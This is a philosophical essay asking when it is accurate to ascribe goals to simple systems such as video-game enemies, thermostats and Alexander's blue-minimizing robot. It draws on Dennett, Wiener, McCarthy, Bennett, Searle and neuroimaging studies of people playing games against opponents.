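### Seeing a goal and predicting with it

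These examples show how readily people ascribe fears and desires to simple programs, but Dennett's criterion is how well those ascriptions predict what a program does. Pinchbeck is right that anyone can take the intentional stance towards a character that has no mind, and he calls the mind that players project onto it illusory. But taking the stance is easier than predicting well with it, and the predictions are much more accurate in some of his examples than in others.

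The mercenary's hatred of bugs doesn't help us predict anything, because the two men go back to ordinary combat as soon as they notice the player. The beliefs that Dennett invented for a lectern are useless for prediction too.

Ascribing a fear of water to the Trigens works better, because it leads a player to expect them to stay on dry land, and they usually do. But if the player ducks at the water's edge as a Trigen leaps to attack, the Trigen can land in the water and drown. An animal that feared water would presumably be more careful. We can describe both cases more simply by saying that Trigens don't walk into water and that they die if they land in it. Pinchbeck himself ends by explaining that Trigens can't swim, which describes their bodies rather than a belief or desire.

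The intentional stance gives the wrong prediction for the swimming mercenaries, because a rational agent who wanted to kill the player and stay alive would get out of the water. Pinchbeck jokes that they love paddling, but that desire doesn't fit their shouting and wouldn't help us predict what they do on land. On land, the usual desires help us predict their behavior again, since a mercenary can use an alarm box to call for reinforcements, as someone who wanted help would. In the water, we only need to know that they stay put.

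Calling Halo's Grunts cowards is a convenient summary of their behaviour, and a somewhat better one than saying the Doom monster wants to kill, but players could manage without it. Bungie started from the idea that Grunts are cowards and derived their behaviour from it, so they run when the Elite is killed and also hide when the player targets them. The word "coward" thus covers several rules, and a player who has it in mind can guess what a Grunt will do in a new situation. The scream and the waving arms also help, because they show that the Grunt has switched to fleeing. But a player who thinks of Grunts as cowards would also expect things that never happen. Pinchbeck notes, for example, that a Grunt never begs for its life. And players can make the prediction that matters most in a fight just as well from the rule "kill the Elite and the Grunts will run".

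In early play tests, Grunts already ran when an Elite died, but none of the testers noticed. Dennett counts a pattern as real whether or not anyone has found it, so the testers' failure to notice this one doesn't make it less real.

Designers can improve players' predictions by changing how an enemy looks, without changing its code. Pinchbeck observes that the demons and zombies in *Doom 3* rarely take advantage of their surroundings, and that players accept this because they don't expect much from zombies. If the same code controlled characters who looked like trained soldiers, players would wrongly expect them to use cover. So when players predict an enemy badly, the artwork may have led them to attribute the wrong beliefs and desires to it, and they might still predict it well by attributing different ones.

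In *Expressive AI*, Mateas (2003) treats game AI as the part of a game's behaviour that players understand best by reading it as the pursuit of goals, together with the code that supports this reading. Enemies in shooters count as game AI because players can interpret them as wanting to kill and to avoid being killed, whereas the ships in *Space Invaders* move mechanically and belong to the game's physics. Mateas also collected players' descriptions of the four ghosts that hunt Pac-Man through a maze. The players agreed on little except that the red ghost chases him directly. One player said that the pink ghost moves at random, and another said that it sets ambushes. One thought that the blue ghost was shy until Pac-Man came too close, while another thought that it just tended to wander.

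Mateas counts this disagreement as a success, because behaviour that supports several readings gives the ghosts an "inner life". But some readings predict the ghosts' behaviour better than others. Toru Iwatani, the game's designer, said in an interview that one ghost heads for a point a few dots in front of Pac-Man's mouth. A player who expects that ghost to ambush them will do better than one who expects it to wander.

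### Shapes and opponents in the laboratory

People ascribe goals to things much simpler than ghosts. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a film of about two and a half minutes, in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film in geometrical terms. The others described the movements as the actions of living beings, mostly people.

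A viewer of the film might correctly guess that the small triangle will escape the large one, but the film runs the same way whatever anyone does. Neither triangle would go around an obstacle placed in front of the screen. Because the shapes respond to nothing, they support far fewer predictions than a Grunt, whose behavior depends on whether its leader is alive.

In many brain-imaging experiments, there is no pattern to predict. Gallagher and colleagues (2002; abstract in PsychTable's online database entry *Intentional Stance*) scanned volunteers while they played rock, paper, scissors. The volunteers believed they were playing the experimenter in one condition and a computer in the other, but the opponent's moves were random in both. Only one region, the anterior paracingulate cortex towards the front of the brain, was more active when they believed they were facing a person. The same region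 had been active in earlier studies of how people think about other minds.

No strategy can beat such an opponent. Suppose it picks each of the three gestures with probability 1/3, regardless of what has happened before, and the player picks rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Each gesture beats exactly one other, so the player's chance of winning a round is

r/3 + p/3 + s/3 = 1/3,

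because r, p and s add up to 1. A player who ascribes a clever plan to the opponent will win no more often than one who always plays rock. The volunteers took the intentional stance towards something that fails Dennett's criterion completely. A review, *The role of social cognition in decision making*, makes a related point about a similar experiment: what people believed about their partners produced the effect, and the actual play did not.

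Gallagher's comparison does not show whether the volunteers responded to a human or to an opponent with a strategy. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, separated the two. Their 24 participants played 50 rounds against each of four supposed opponents: a professional player, a person following a script, an intelligent program that analysed their strategy, and a program following a script. All four were the same program making random moves. No participant expressed doubt about the opponents, and participants' win rates did not differ significantly between them.

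When participants believed the opponent was trying to win, a wide network of brain regions associated with thinking about other minds became more active, whether they thought the opponent was a person or a program. Believing the opponent was human made a difference in only two parts of this network. The result fits Dennett's view that the intentional stance isn't reserved for people. It also suggests that people use the stance less when they think their opponent is just following a script.

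Earlier studies gave conflicting results for machines. In *Can Machines Think?*, Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008) had 20 men play a game of cooperation and betrayal against a computer, a pair of Lego robot arms, a robot that looked like a child, and a man. All four opponents' responses were random. Activity in two brain regions associated with thinking about other minds rose steadily from the computer to the man. In *How do we think machines think?*, Chaminade, Rosset and colleagues (2012) analysed data from 18 men who played rock, paper, scissors against a person, a small robot said to have artificial intelligence, and a computer that played at random. They found that similar regions responded only to the person.

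Chaminade and colleagues also attribute to Dennett the view that an artificial intelligence can't be intentional however complex its computations are, which seems to conflict with what he wrote about the chess computer. The findings may conflict because the samples were small, or because of what the participants saw and heard about each machine. In *Beyond human-likeness*, a 2024 study, participants watched videos of a human and two robots reacting to wins and losses. The more human-looking robot had plain lights for eyes, while the other looked like a machine with a forklift but had expressive, pixelated eyes. The main finding was that seeming social mattered more than looking human when people attributed mental states to robots. This would support Pinchbeck's claim that simple signs have a large effect.

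Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2026), in *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal in theory of mind brain*, object that previous studies mostly compared one kind of opponent with another and lacked a proper control task. They introduced their 46 participants to an experimenter and told them this person would be their opponent in rock, paper, scissors. In the control task, participants only had to pick out a shape that the experimenters had named. Several brain regions associated with thinking about other minds were more active during the game. Participants repeated their previous gesture 27.4% of the time, below the 33.3% expected by chance, and 25.8% of the time after a win. The researchers take this as a sign that participants were trying to outwit an opponent who might notice a successful habit.

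These efforts made no difference, because the researchers had fixed the results in advance at equal numbers of wins, losses and draws. The evidence for mind-reading is also weaker than it looks. The control task involved no guessing, so some of the extra brain activity may come from making a difficult choice. People also tend to avoid repetition when they are just trying to produce a random sequence.

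In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, from March 2026, people played against programs that mimic human players but reason to a fixed depth. In models of this kind, a level 0 player doesn't reason about the opponent, a level 1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and a level 2 player chooses the best reply to level 1. Someone who works out the program's level can play one level higher and win more often than by chance. Unlike with the random opponents, it helps to ask what the program expects, even though it never changes its level. By Dennett's criterion, this gives it a much better claim to be an intentional system than the random opponents have, whether or not the player thinks it has a mind.

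### "The Grunt is afraid" as make-believe

In most of these experiments, the researchers misled people about their opponents. Halo players know that a program controls the Grunts, yet they still say the Grunts are afraid. The American philosopher Kendall Walton offers an explanation in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) that starts from children's games. Suppose two boys playing in the woods agree that tree stumps are bears. Walton calls the stumps props. The agreement makes it fictional, or true in the game, that there is a bear wherever there is a stump, though the stumps are no more like bears than before. If a thicket hides a stump that neither boy has seen, then in the game it hides a bear they don't know about.

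A video game provides more elaborate props. The screen shows a small alien running with its hands in the air, and the speakers play a scream. Conventions that players know from films and other games make it fictional that the Grunt is afraid. It is also fictional that the Grunt is running because its leader has died, even for the many players who never make the connection, just as the boys' game contains a bear they don't know about.

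We can't infer anything about the Grunt's program from its scream and waving arms. Suppose Bungie had replaced the scream with a calm order to regroup, and the waving arms with a steady jog. The code would respond to the Elite's death in the same way and send the Grunt along the same route, but players would see an orderly retreat.

In the same way, "it wants to kill me" can be true in the fiction whether or not the program has a goal. To settle whether it has one, we would have to look at the program's behavior or code.

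Talking within the fiction can nevertheless help players predict the program. Someone who thinks "that Grunt is terrified, so it will keep running" is often right, because the developers tied the scream to the decision to flee. The fiction is less helpful with the mercenaries in the water, whose behavior follows from the program but makes little sense in the story. Walton discusses questions that are silly to ask about a fiction, such as why everyone in Leonardo's *Last Supper* sits on the same side of the table. They sit that way because of how Leonardo wanted to arrange the picture, not because of anything about the diners. Players can similarly explain the mercenaries' swimming by the program instead of looking for a reason in the story why they would choose it over survival.

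Hartmann, in *The “Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames” Model*, doubts that players keep the fiction firmly in mind. Most players tell interviewers that they know the game isn't real, but he argues that they can still feel as if the characters were alive. A fast, automatic process responds to the characters' eyes, voices and movement, while a slower one supplies the knowledge that they are only pixels. In one study he cites, people reported feeling that they were hurting a virtual character although they knew this was impossible. In another, players felt less guilt about fighting monsters than about fighting human characters.

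If Hartmann is right, seeing fear in a Grunt is more like an involuntary reaction than like agreeing to treat stumps as bears. Heider and Simmel's students hadn't agreed to play make-believe either. Walton could reply that props often prompt us to imagine things without our deciding to. But this disagreement is about what happens in the player. Players would react the same way to the scream and waving arms whatever code made the Grunt run, so an automatic feeling that the Grunt is afraid is no better evidence about the program than a deliberate pretence.

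## The thermostat and how simple a system with a goal can be

Engineers and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether a thermostat has a goal. Players feel that a screaming Grunt is afraid, but a thermostat has no face or voice to give anyone that impression, so engineers and philosophers have had to argue from what the device does.

### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project was unsuccessful, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to connect purpose with systems that narrow the gap between current conditions and a target. The two men developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow,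 1943) classified behaviour by input and output alone, ignoring what is inside the thing that behaves.

They first set aside passive behaviour, in which the thing does not supply its own energy, as when someone throws an object. They called active behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They admitted that this was vague, but denied that every machine is purposeful. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's hands don't move towards any final condition. People can use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random. A torpedo that steers towards its target has a built-in purpose because it uses negative feedback, in which signals from the target show how far off course the torpedo is and restrain any movement that would overshoot.

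A heated room shows what feedback adds. Suppose that every ten minutes the room loses 5% of the difference between its temperature and the temperature outdoors, and that a boiler running for the whole ten minutes adds 1.5 °C. If the boiler runs for a fraction f of the time, the room settles where gain and loss balance:

1.5 × f = 0.05 × (indoors − outdoors), so indoors = outdoors + 30 × f.

When it is 5 °C outdoors, someone who wants a room at 20 °C can set a timer to run the boiler for half of every hour, since 5 + 30 × ½ = 20. The timer needs one press of a button and measures nothing afterwards. A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the boiler on when the room cools to 19 °C and off when it warms to 21 °C. The table shows what happens when the weather changes.

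| Outdoors | Room with the timer | Room with the thermostat | How much the thermostat runs the boiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 30 °C | 19 to 21 °C | One-sixth of the time |
| 5 °C | 20 °C | 19 to 21 °C | Half the time |
| −5 °C | 10 °C | 19 to 21 °C | Five-sixths of the time |
| −15 °C | 0 °C | 15 °C | All the time |

The timer does the same thing in every row and its results vary, while the thermostat adjusts what it does and keeps the result nearly constant until the boiler reaches its limit.

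Feedback can also make things worse. Suppose an enemy turns to face the player, and each turn is g times as large as its present error. Its next error is then

new error = (1 − g) × old error.

If g is ½, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. If g is 2.5, the enemy swings past the player and ends up 15 degrees off on the other side, then 22.5 degrees off, then almost 34. Rosenblueth and his co-authors described growing swings like these in a machine that chases a moving light. They compared the machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When the patient brings a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback.

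### Is "see player, shoot player" more like the timer or the thermostat?

The answer depends on which outcome we take to be the five-line enemy's goal. If the goal is the player's death, the enemy is like the timer. It shoots the same way whether the player has 100 points of health or 5, and it does not correct for a miss. If the player's body stays in view, the enemy keeps shooting at it, because its rule does not check whether the player is dead.

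If the goal is to have no player in view, the enemy is like the thermostat. It shoots when it sees a player, the shooting tends to remove the player from view, and it stops when the player is gone. But this goal is met just as fully when a player ducks behind a crate as when a player dies and the game clears the body away. So the feedback in the rule supports ascribing a goal to the enemy, though not the one that players ascribe.

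The 1943 paper's category of purposeful behaviour without feedback could cover an enemy's single shot. The category includes a frog's strike at a fly, which is so fast that signals from the frog's eyes could hardly correct it once it has begun. This is hard to reconcile with a remark in the same paper that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues seem to mean that the fly's position must guide the strike before it begins, but need not correct it on the way. On that reading, the enemy's shot is purposeful too, because the player's position sets its aim, whereas a gun needs somebody else to aim it.

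The Doom monsters fit the feedback account better. A monster compares its own coordinates with its target's and walks so as to reduce the difference, much as the torpedo does. The paper would class this as non-predictive, like an amoeba following whatever it is reacting to. By contrast, a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and the ghost that heads for a point in front of Pac-Man does roughly the same. A Doom monster also checks whether its target is still alive and breaks off the attack if it isn't. So on the feedback account, a zombieman has the goal that its current target be dead, in the same on-off sense that a thermostat has the goal of 20 °C.

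That result is generous, because the feedback account requires only that reaching the goal should change what the system does. The zombieman shoots at an invulnerable player exactly as it shoots at any other, and the boiler keeps running on the coldest day in the table. Neither switches to a different method when it fails, which would count against both of them under William James's test with the wall.

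### Goals that are absent or impossible

Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* was an early critique of the 1943 paper. Taylor and another American philosopher, Israel Scheffler, objected that behaviour can be directed at something that isn't there. A man can feel in his pocket for matches that he left at home, and alchemists spent their lives looking for a philosopher's stone that never existed. Scheffler's example was a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. If purpose requires signals from the goal, then the man, the alchemists and the cat have no purpose, because they receive no signals from what they are looking for.

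The thermostat suggests a reply, since it receives no signals from its target temperature of 20 °C. It compares a reading with a setting, and the room may never reach that setting, for example when it is −15 °C outdoors. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin's later defence of negative feedback as the basis of purpose, argues that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. A thermostat likewise controls the reading at its sensor, and controls the room's temperature only indirectly. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the boiler stays off even while the room freezes. A cat at an empty hole could be trying to bring about the sight and feel of a mouse, and it can try to do so even if no mouse is there.

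This deals with impossible goals better than with absent ones. The thermostat's setting is a number on the same scale as its reading, so we can easily say what would count as a match. It is much harder to say what inside the cat makes its goal a mouse and not merely something small, grey and warm. Feedback explains how a system closes the gap between its current state and its setting, but not what the setting represents. The searching enemy described at the start, which walks to where the player last stood, raises the same difficulty on a small scale. An onlooker would say it is looking for the player, but the code compares the enemy's position with stored coordinates, and would do the same if they marked the position of a hat.

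### McCarthy's three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribed beliefs as well as a goal to thermostats. His example in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) works like the thermostat in the table, with a band of two degrees in which it leaves the heating as it is. McCarthy says it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and that its one goal is for the room to be OK. It has no opinion about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also does not understand the concept "too cold", since the words belong to our language and not to the device.

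McCarthy wrote that a thermostat's operation "can be well understood" without these beliefs. He ascribed them anyway because a very simple case makes it clearer what the ascription involves, and because he wanted to provoke people who regarded talk of machine beliefs as intellectually sloppy. He was mainly interested in programs, and for those he distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions. An ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us predict, repair or improve the machine. Ascribing beliefs to the thermostat is legitimate, but he thought the intellectual benefit was modest.

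Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat still has some use. One thermostat may contain a strip of metal that bends in the heat and another a microchip, yet "it thinks the room is too cold" predicts what both will do. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve. He would also say that a thermostat still knows the room is cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because a repairer then knows to check the wires and leave the sensor alone.

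McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs apply even to programs whose complete code we have, so they are relevant to *Doom*. We usually can't observe a program's exact state while it runs, and simulating it may take far too long. Beliefs and goals may also be easier to follow than the code, and closer to what the designer had in mind. These reasons all concern limits on what people can find out and work out. They show why someone might want to say that a monster has a goal. For this to be legitimate, McCarthy requires only that the ascription meet certain criteria.

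By those criteria, a system's beliefs should be as consistent as possible and change sensibly with what it observes, and its behaviour should be somewhat rational given its goals. When two ascriptions account for the same behaviour, McCarthy also prefers the more economical one. We can give the five-line enemy the belief that a player is in view and the belief that none is, one for each branch of its rule. No branch corresponds to the belief that the player is dead. McCarthy's method therefore gives the enemy the more economical goal of having no player in view, which the feedback account also supported, rather than the goal of killing the player.

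### A light switch that wants to help

If a system has a goal whenever we can coherently ascribe one to it, even things simpler than a thermostat have goals. *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) describes a light switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current whenever it likes, and does so exactly when it believes we want it to. In this description, we tell the switch what we want by flicking it. Shoham considers the description coherent but says that it "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply.

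He still allows mental descriptions of machines, and his paper proposes a way of writing programs whose parts have beliefs and commitments, but he sets three conditions. First, there must be a precise theory of the mental term, and it should roughly match ordinary usage. Second, the part of the machine we apply the term to must obey the theory. Third, the theory must be of real use in analysing or designing the machine. Without such conditions, he says, a programmer who labels one component "belief" might as well call it "F112".

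Shoham's example of success comes from computer networks. Engineers found themselves reasoning that processor A does not yet know that the network is working again, and that processor B knows that A does not know, and so will not send its next message. Researchers made this precise by saying that a processor knows something if it is true in every state the whole network could be in, given that processor's own state. They could then prove things about the network that would have been very cumbersome to state in any other way.

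A programmer who gives a game enemy a variable called "hatred" and uses it only to choose between two growls meets none of these conditions. The five-line enemy does little better. We can define "wants no player in view" precisely enough, and the code fits that definition, but we don't need the definition because "if the player is visible, shoot" is shorter and more informative. The enemy and the light switch both fail Shoham's third condition, which is also the one that depends most on who is asking. A player who has never seen the code may find it useful to say the enemy has a goal. Shoham accepts this dependence, since he holds that a thing is an agent only because somebody has chosen to analyse it in these terms. But it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know whether the enemy has a goal regardless of who is looking.

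### What a thermostat's states are about

Dennett wanted an answer that does not vary with the observer, and he used the thermostat to work towards one in *True Believers*. He calls it about as degenerate an intentional system as could hold our attention for more than a moment. He allows it half a dozen beliefs, including one about the boiler, and fewer desires, "going along with the gag". He then takes most of this back, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most, we should say it believes that some A is too F, and that if it wants A to be less F it should do K. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it to a float and a tap, or control the speed of a train with other connections.

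Suppose engineers improve the thermostat. They give it an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without a redesign. Eventually we can't think of any other setting in which it would work, and Dennett says that we then say it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats.

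So although his definition mentions only behaviour, he thinks that in practice it severely constrains what a believer is like inside. A system can't respond to its surroundings in so many ways without a complicated internal organisation. If someone moves the simple thermostat from a room to a water tank, it carries on as before, whereas the rich one would detect the change and adjust to it.

The five-line enemy is as easy to move to a new use as the simple thermostat. The same five lines run a car park if we replace "player" with "car" and "shoot" with "raise the barrier", or a friendly shopkeeper if we only replace "shoot" with "wave". The killing comes entirely from what the game attaches to the word "shoot", not from the structure of the rule. A Doom monster is slightly harder to move because its code also deals with distances, walls, noises and injuries, but a programmer could turn it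 into a sheepdog in an afternoon by changing what the attack does.

Dennett does not say how much enrichment is enough. He admits that his list of things on which the intentional stance works mixes serious ascriptions with metaphors and even "outright frauds". He declines to separate the things that really have beliefs and desires from those we only treat as if they had them, because he thinks the work would either never end or end only when somebody drew a line by decree. He thinks the difference between a thermostat and a person is enormous but one of degree, and that no single improvement to the thermostat turns a device without beliefs into one that has them.

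The engineers' improvements make it plausible that no sharp line separates systems with beliefs from systems without them. It would be odd to say that the thermostat got its first real belief when the engineers added the ear, or the location of Winnipeg. But some systems could still be at the very bottom of the scale, and Dennett's account leaves it unclear whether a simple thermostat has a tiny amount of belief or none.

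### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett thinks that a thermostat has no goals. He counts himself in Dennett's camp but wants a rule that excludes thermostats, and he arrives at it by asking why we should explain behaviour by goals when a chemical or mechanical explanation is deeper and more precise. His answer is that goals can show us a unity that the mechanical explanations miss. He prefers this to saying that we often don't know the mechanical explanation, or that everyone is free to look at things as they please.

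Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This behaviour gets it food, but Bennett won't allow us to say that the creature wants food, because we can fully describe the behaviour as one kind of stimulus setting off one kind of movement. Now suppose another animal runs after one meal, swims after another and climbs for a third, prompted sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. Each episode has its own mechanical explanation, but the situations share only that the animal can do something in them that will get it food, and the movements share only that they tend to get it food. We can't describe what the episodes have in common without mentioning food-getting, and this entitles us to attribute a desire for food to the animal.

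Bennett calls this the unity condition, which allows talk of beliefs and desires only where it unites otherwise disparate episodes. Because animals make mistakes, he loosens it slightly. The situation must either offer food or resemble, to an animal with those senses, situations that do. The movement must be one that would probably have brought food if the situation had offered it.

A thermostat fails Bennett's condition because it has one kind of input, one kind of output and one mechanism connecting them. Bennett grants that it has the basic structure of a goal, since it does something when and because doing so tends to bring about a certain result. He also accepts that the condition is a matter of degree, but adds that some things can be too low on the scale to count. The creature with the tentacles fails in the same way, so the failure does not depend on being a machine.

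The five-line enemy fails too. "Whenever the player is visible, it shoots" has exactly the form of the sentence about the tentacles. Consider instead an enemy with three rules:

```
if the player is in the open:
    shoot
if the player is behind cover:
    walk round to the side
if its own health is below half:
    call for help
```

The enemy shoots when its line of sight to the player is clear, walks when it is blocked, and shouts when a number in its own record is low. These actions have little in common physically, but each tends to get the player killed, so "it wants the player dead" covers all three, just as "it wants food" covers an animal's running, swimming and climbing.

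A sceptic will answer that the list of three rules also explains everything the enemy does, without mentioning a goal. Bennett holds that an explanation in terms of goals must also predict, which gives us a way to decide between the two explanations. Suppose the player is standing next to a barrel of petrol. Anyone who thinks the enemy has the goal will expect it to shoot the barrel, but the list contains no rule about barrels. If the enemy ignores the barrel, and a ladder and an open window as well, then citing the goal only summarises the three rules we already knew.

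Bennett also asks what could justify expecting an animal to get food in a new way because we have seen it get food in other ways. One basis is evolution, which preserved the animal's various mechanisms because they all brought in food. The other is learning, since an animal that can find out what works will probably have found out more than we have seen. He sets special creation aside but concedes that one form of it would also justify the expectation. Game enemies are specially created by designers, who choose an enemy's rules because they threaten the player. Someone who has seen an enemy shoot, flank and call for help therefore has some reason to expect it to threaten the player in a fourth way, even if everything it does is a fixed script. This is compatible with Bennett's account, which allows that an animal with perfectly rigid responses could in theory qualify as having a goal.

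The three-rule enemy therefore has a stronger claim to a goal than the thermostat, but still a weak one. The claim grows with the number of separate rules that serve the same end, and with how often each new rule a player discovers serves it too. Bennett's condition also helps decide which goal to ascribe, because the goal has to fit all the episodes. Suppose the designers make the enemy's first shot miss on purpose and have it shout before it flanks. These actions don't help it kill the player, but together with its other actions they force the player to keep moving. "It wants to keep the player on the run" would then unite the behaviour better than "it wants to kill".

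The condition is less clear about what counts as a single kind of movement or a single mechanism. A Doom monster walks, bites and shoots, which could count as three kinds of output or as one, "approach and attack". On Bennett's view, we should ask whether the shorter description leaves anything out, and for the Doom monster it leaves out very little.

### Searle's falling stone

John Searle, an American philosopher and lifelong critic of such claims about machines, thought they rested on a mistake. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls McCarthy's remark about thermostats his all-time favourite exaggerated claim for the computer. Searle had once asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and said he admired McCarthy's courage in listing the three beliefs without hesitation.

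Searle argued against the view by reductio, showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. If a thing has desires whenever we can explain its behaviour by ascribing desires to it, then a falling stone has a desire, because it behaves just as it would if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and believed that going straight down was the way to get there. By the same reasoning, so does everything else in the universe. He concluded, most fully in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), that we must distinguish intrinsic intentionality from as-if intentionality. A person can literally be thirsty, but we call a dry lawn thirsty only in a manner of speaking, and the same is true when we say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold.

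Tomasik accepts the conclusion that Searle finds absurd. He already holds that sentience comes in degrees and that we can see it more or less clearly in many kinds of system. He writes that if human sentience is a boulder, that of today's game characters might be a grain of sand. On this view, a stone with a tiny share of a goal is only the next step down. The position is consistent, and it spares him from saying where goals begin. But he doesn't have to take that step, because a property can come in degrees and still be completely absent from some things, as Bennett's remark about the bottom of the scale implies. And if stones have goals too, saying that a zombieman has one is uninformative unless we also say how much more of a goal it has than the stone.

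Dennett can resist the reductio at an earlier point. His objection to attributing beliefs to the lectern also applies to the stone, since we already know that unsupported stones fall and choose a desire to match. Taking that desire seriously would even mislead us, because a stone that wanted to reach the centre of the earth would roll off a table. Physics misses no pattern here, since the law of gravity covers every fall and the orbits of the planets.

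The other accounts also exclude the stone. Rosenblueth and his co-authors would call its fall passive, because the stone does not supply the energy. McCarthy says that his preference for economy leaves stones without beliefs, though he has in mind stones that lie still. A falling stone moves, but its supposed belief never changes, so we learn nothing about the stone's state by ascribing it. Bennett would exclude the stone because all its falls share a single mechanism. Searle's argument therefore defeats the view that any ascription which fits the behaviour is true, but not the view that an ascription is justified only if it adds something.

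Dennett's defence is not conclusive, because he includes lightning on his list, and a bolt that "wants" the best way to ground is not very different from a stone that "wants" to go down. He would have to say that the stance is slightly more useful for lightning, which seems to choose between paths. This is consistent with his refusal to draw a line, but it means he can only rank the stone very low and can't rule it out on principle.

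Searle could also accept everything about prediction and still object that the usefulness of describing the thermostat as wanting something is a fact about us, while whether a man is thirsty doesn't depend on who finds it useful to say so. Dennett replies that the success of the stance is an objective fact too. They still disagree about whether there is more to wanting than that success. Searle thinks wanting also requires a conscious mind, or at least a brain that could bring the want to consciousness. By his standard, every enemy discussed so far has only as-if goals, and better tactics wouldn't change that. Someone who shares his view of consciousness will find this decisive. But his standard doesn't distinguish between the five-line enemy, the zombieman and the enemy with three rules, so it can't explain why "it wants to kill me" is a better guide to one of them than to another.

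## The blue-minimizing robot and running a program without pursuing a goal

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, argues that a simple program can lack a goal for reasons that have nothing to do with consciousness. His example, in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), is a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. It repeatedly rolls forward a little, sweeps the camera around and measures the colours in the image. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser where the blue appears, and rolls on.

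Anyone who watched the robot for a while would call it a machine for destroying blue things and start to guess why somebody built it. It might be a surgical robot that destroys cancer cells marked with blue dye, or the US Department of Homeland Security might have built it to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms.

### The hologram, the lens and the clever module

Alexander puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that produces a hologram of a blue object. The robot does nothing when its camera sweeps over the projector. When the camera reaches the hologram, the robot fires, and the beam passes through. This happens every time, although shooting the projector would get rid of the blue at once.

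Next, someone fits a colour-inverting lens over the camera. If the camera records each colour as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, inversion replaces every amount x with 255 − x. Pure yellow is (255, 255, 0), so through the lens it registers as (0, 0, 255), pure blue. The robot now fires at yellow things and ignores blue ones. It does nothing to stop the person fitting the lens, unless that person is wearing blue, and it doesn't correct for the lens afterwards.

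Even the description "fires at blue objects" is an interpretation of the robot's program. In RGB, white is (255, 255, 255), so a robot that tested only the blue value would fire at white walls too. Alexander presumably means a test that compares blue with the other two colours, but someone who had seen the robot only among red and blue objects couldn't tell which test it runs.

Finally, he adds a side module with human-level intelligence. The module can't read the robot's code and learns about the robot only by watching what it does, so it concludes that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. Even after someone teaches the module exactly how hologram projectors work, the robot keeps shooting at the hologram. Once the lens is on, the module notices that it is shooting yellow things and may feel ashamed. It consults three advisers. One tells it that robots really care about status, another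 that it contains two agents who disagree about colours, and the third that it must learn techniques for staying focused. Alexander grants that each explanation contains part of the answer, but all three advisers still assume that the robot is a blue-minimizer, which he thinks was the original mistake.

Some readers objected that the module only observes what the robot does. If someone replaced the part of your brain that moves your arms with the laser program, you would conclude that you had lost control of your arms, not that you now cared about blue. The objection is good, because the module's knowledge would make a difference if it were connected to the laser. Alexander's example doesn't show that a robot whose intelligence did control the laser would behave in the same way.

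*Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022) proposes that people do something similar to the module. They work out what a coherent agent that behaved as they have would have been trying to do, then adopt that as a goal. Unlike the module, they can act on the goal, and they pursue it more effectively than before. If the module could aim the laser, it would shoot the projector, and getting rid of blue would become the robot's goal even though the module's explanation of the robot's past behavior was wrong.

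### Alexander's argument

Alexander contrasts two kinds of system. A utility function gives every possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is, and a utility-maximizer chooses the action that it expects to lead to the highest number. A behaviour-executor just does what its program specifies. A utility-maximizer may run a program too, but its program compares outcomes. One can set out his argument like this:

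1. The robot's program ties one action, firing, to one input, a patch that registers as blue.
2. If the robot had the goal of minimizing blue, it would destroy the projector, and it would resist the lens or correct for it.
3. It does none of these things.
4. So it does not have the goal of minimizing blue.
5. We can make some other goal fit all these cases only by adding exceptions after the fact.
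6. So the robot executes behaviour and does not maximize or minimize anything.

He adds that the Department of Homeland Security may well have had a goal, but that the goal became a "lost purpose" as soon as it was turned into code.

The second premise relies on a demanding idea of a goal. It is close to the one in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), where being goal-directed means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The robot makes its supposed favourite outcome more likely in ordinary surroundings, but not consistently. Someone with a less demanding idea of a goal can accept everything Alexander says about the hologram and still reject his conclusion.

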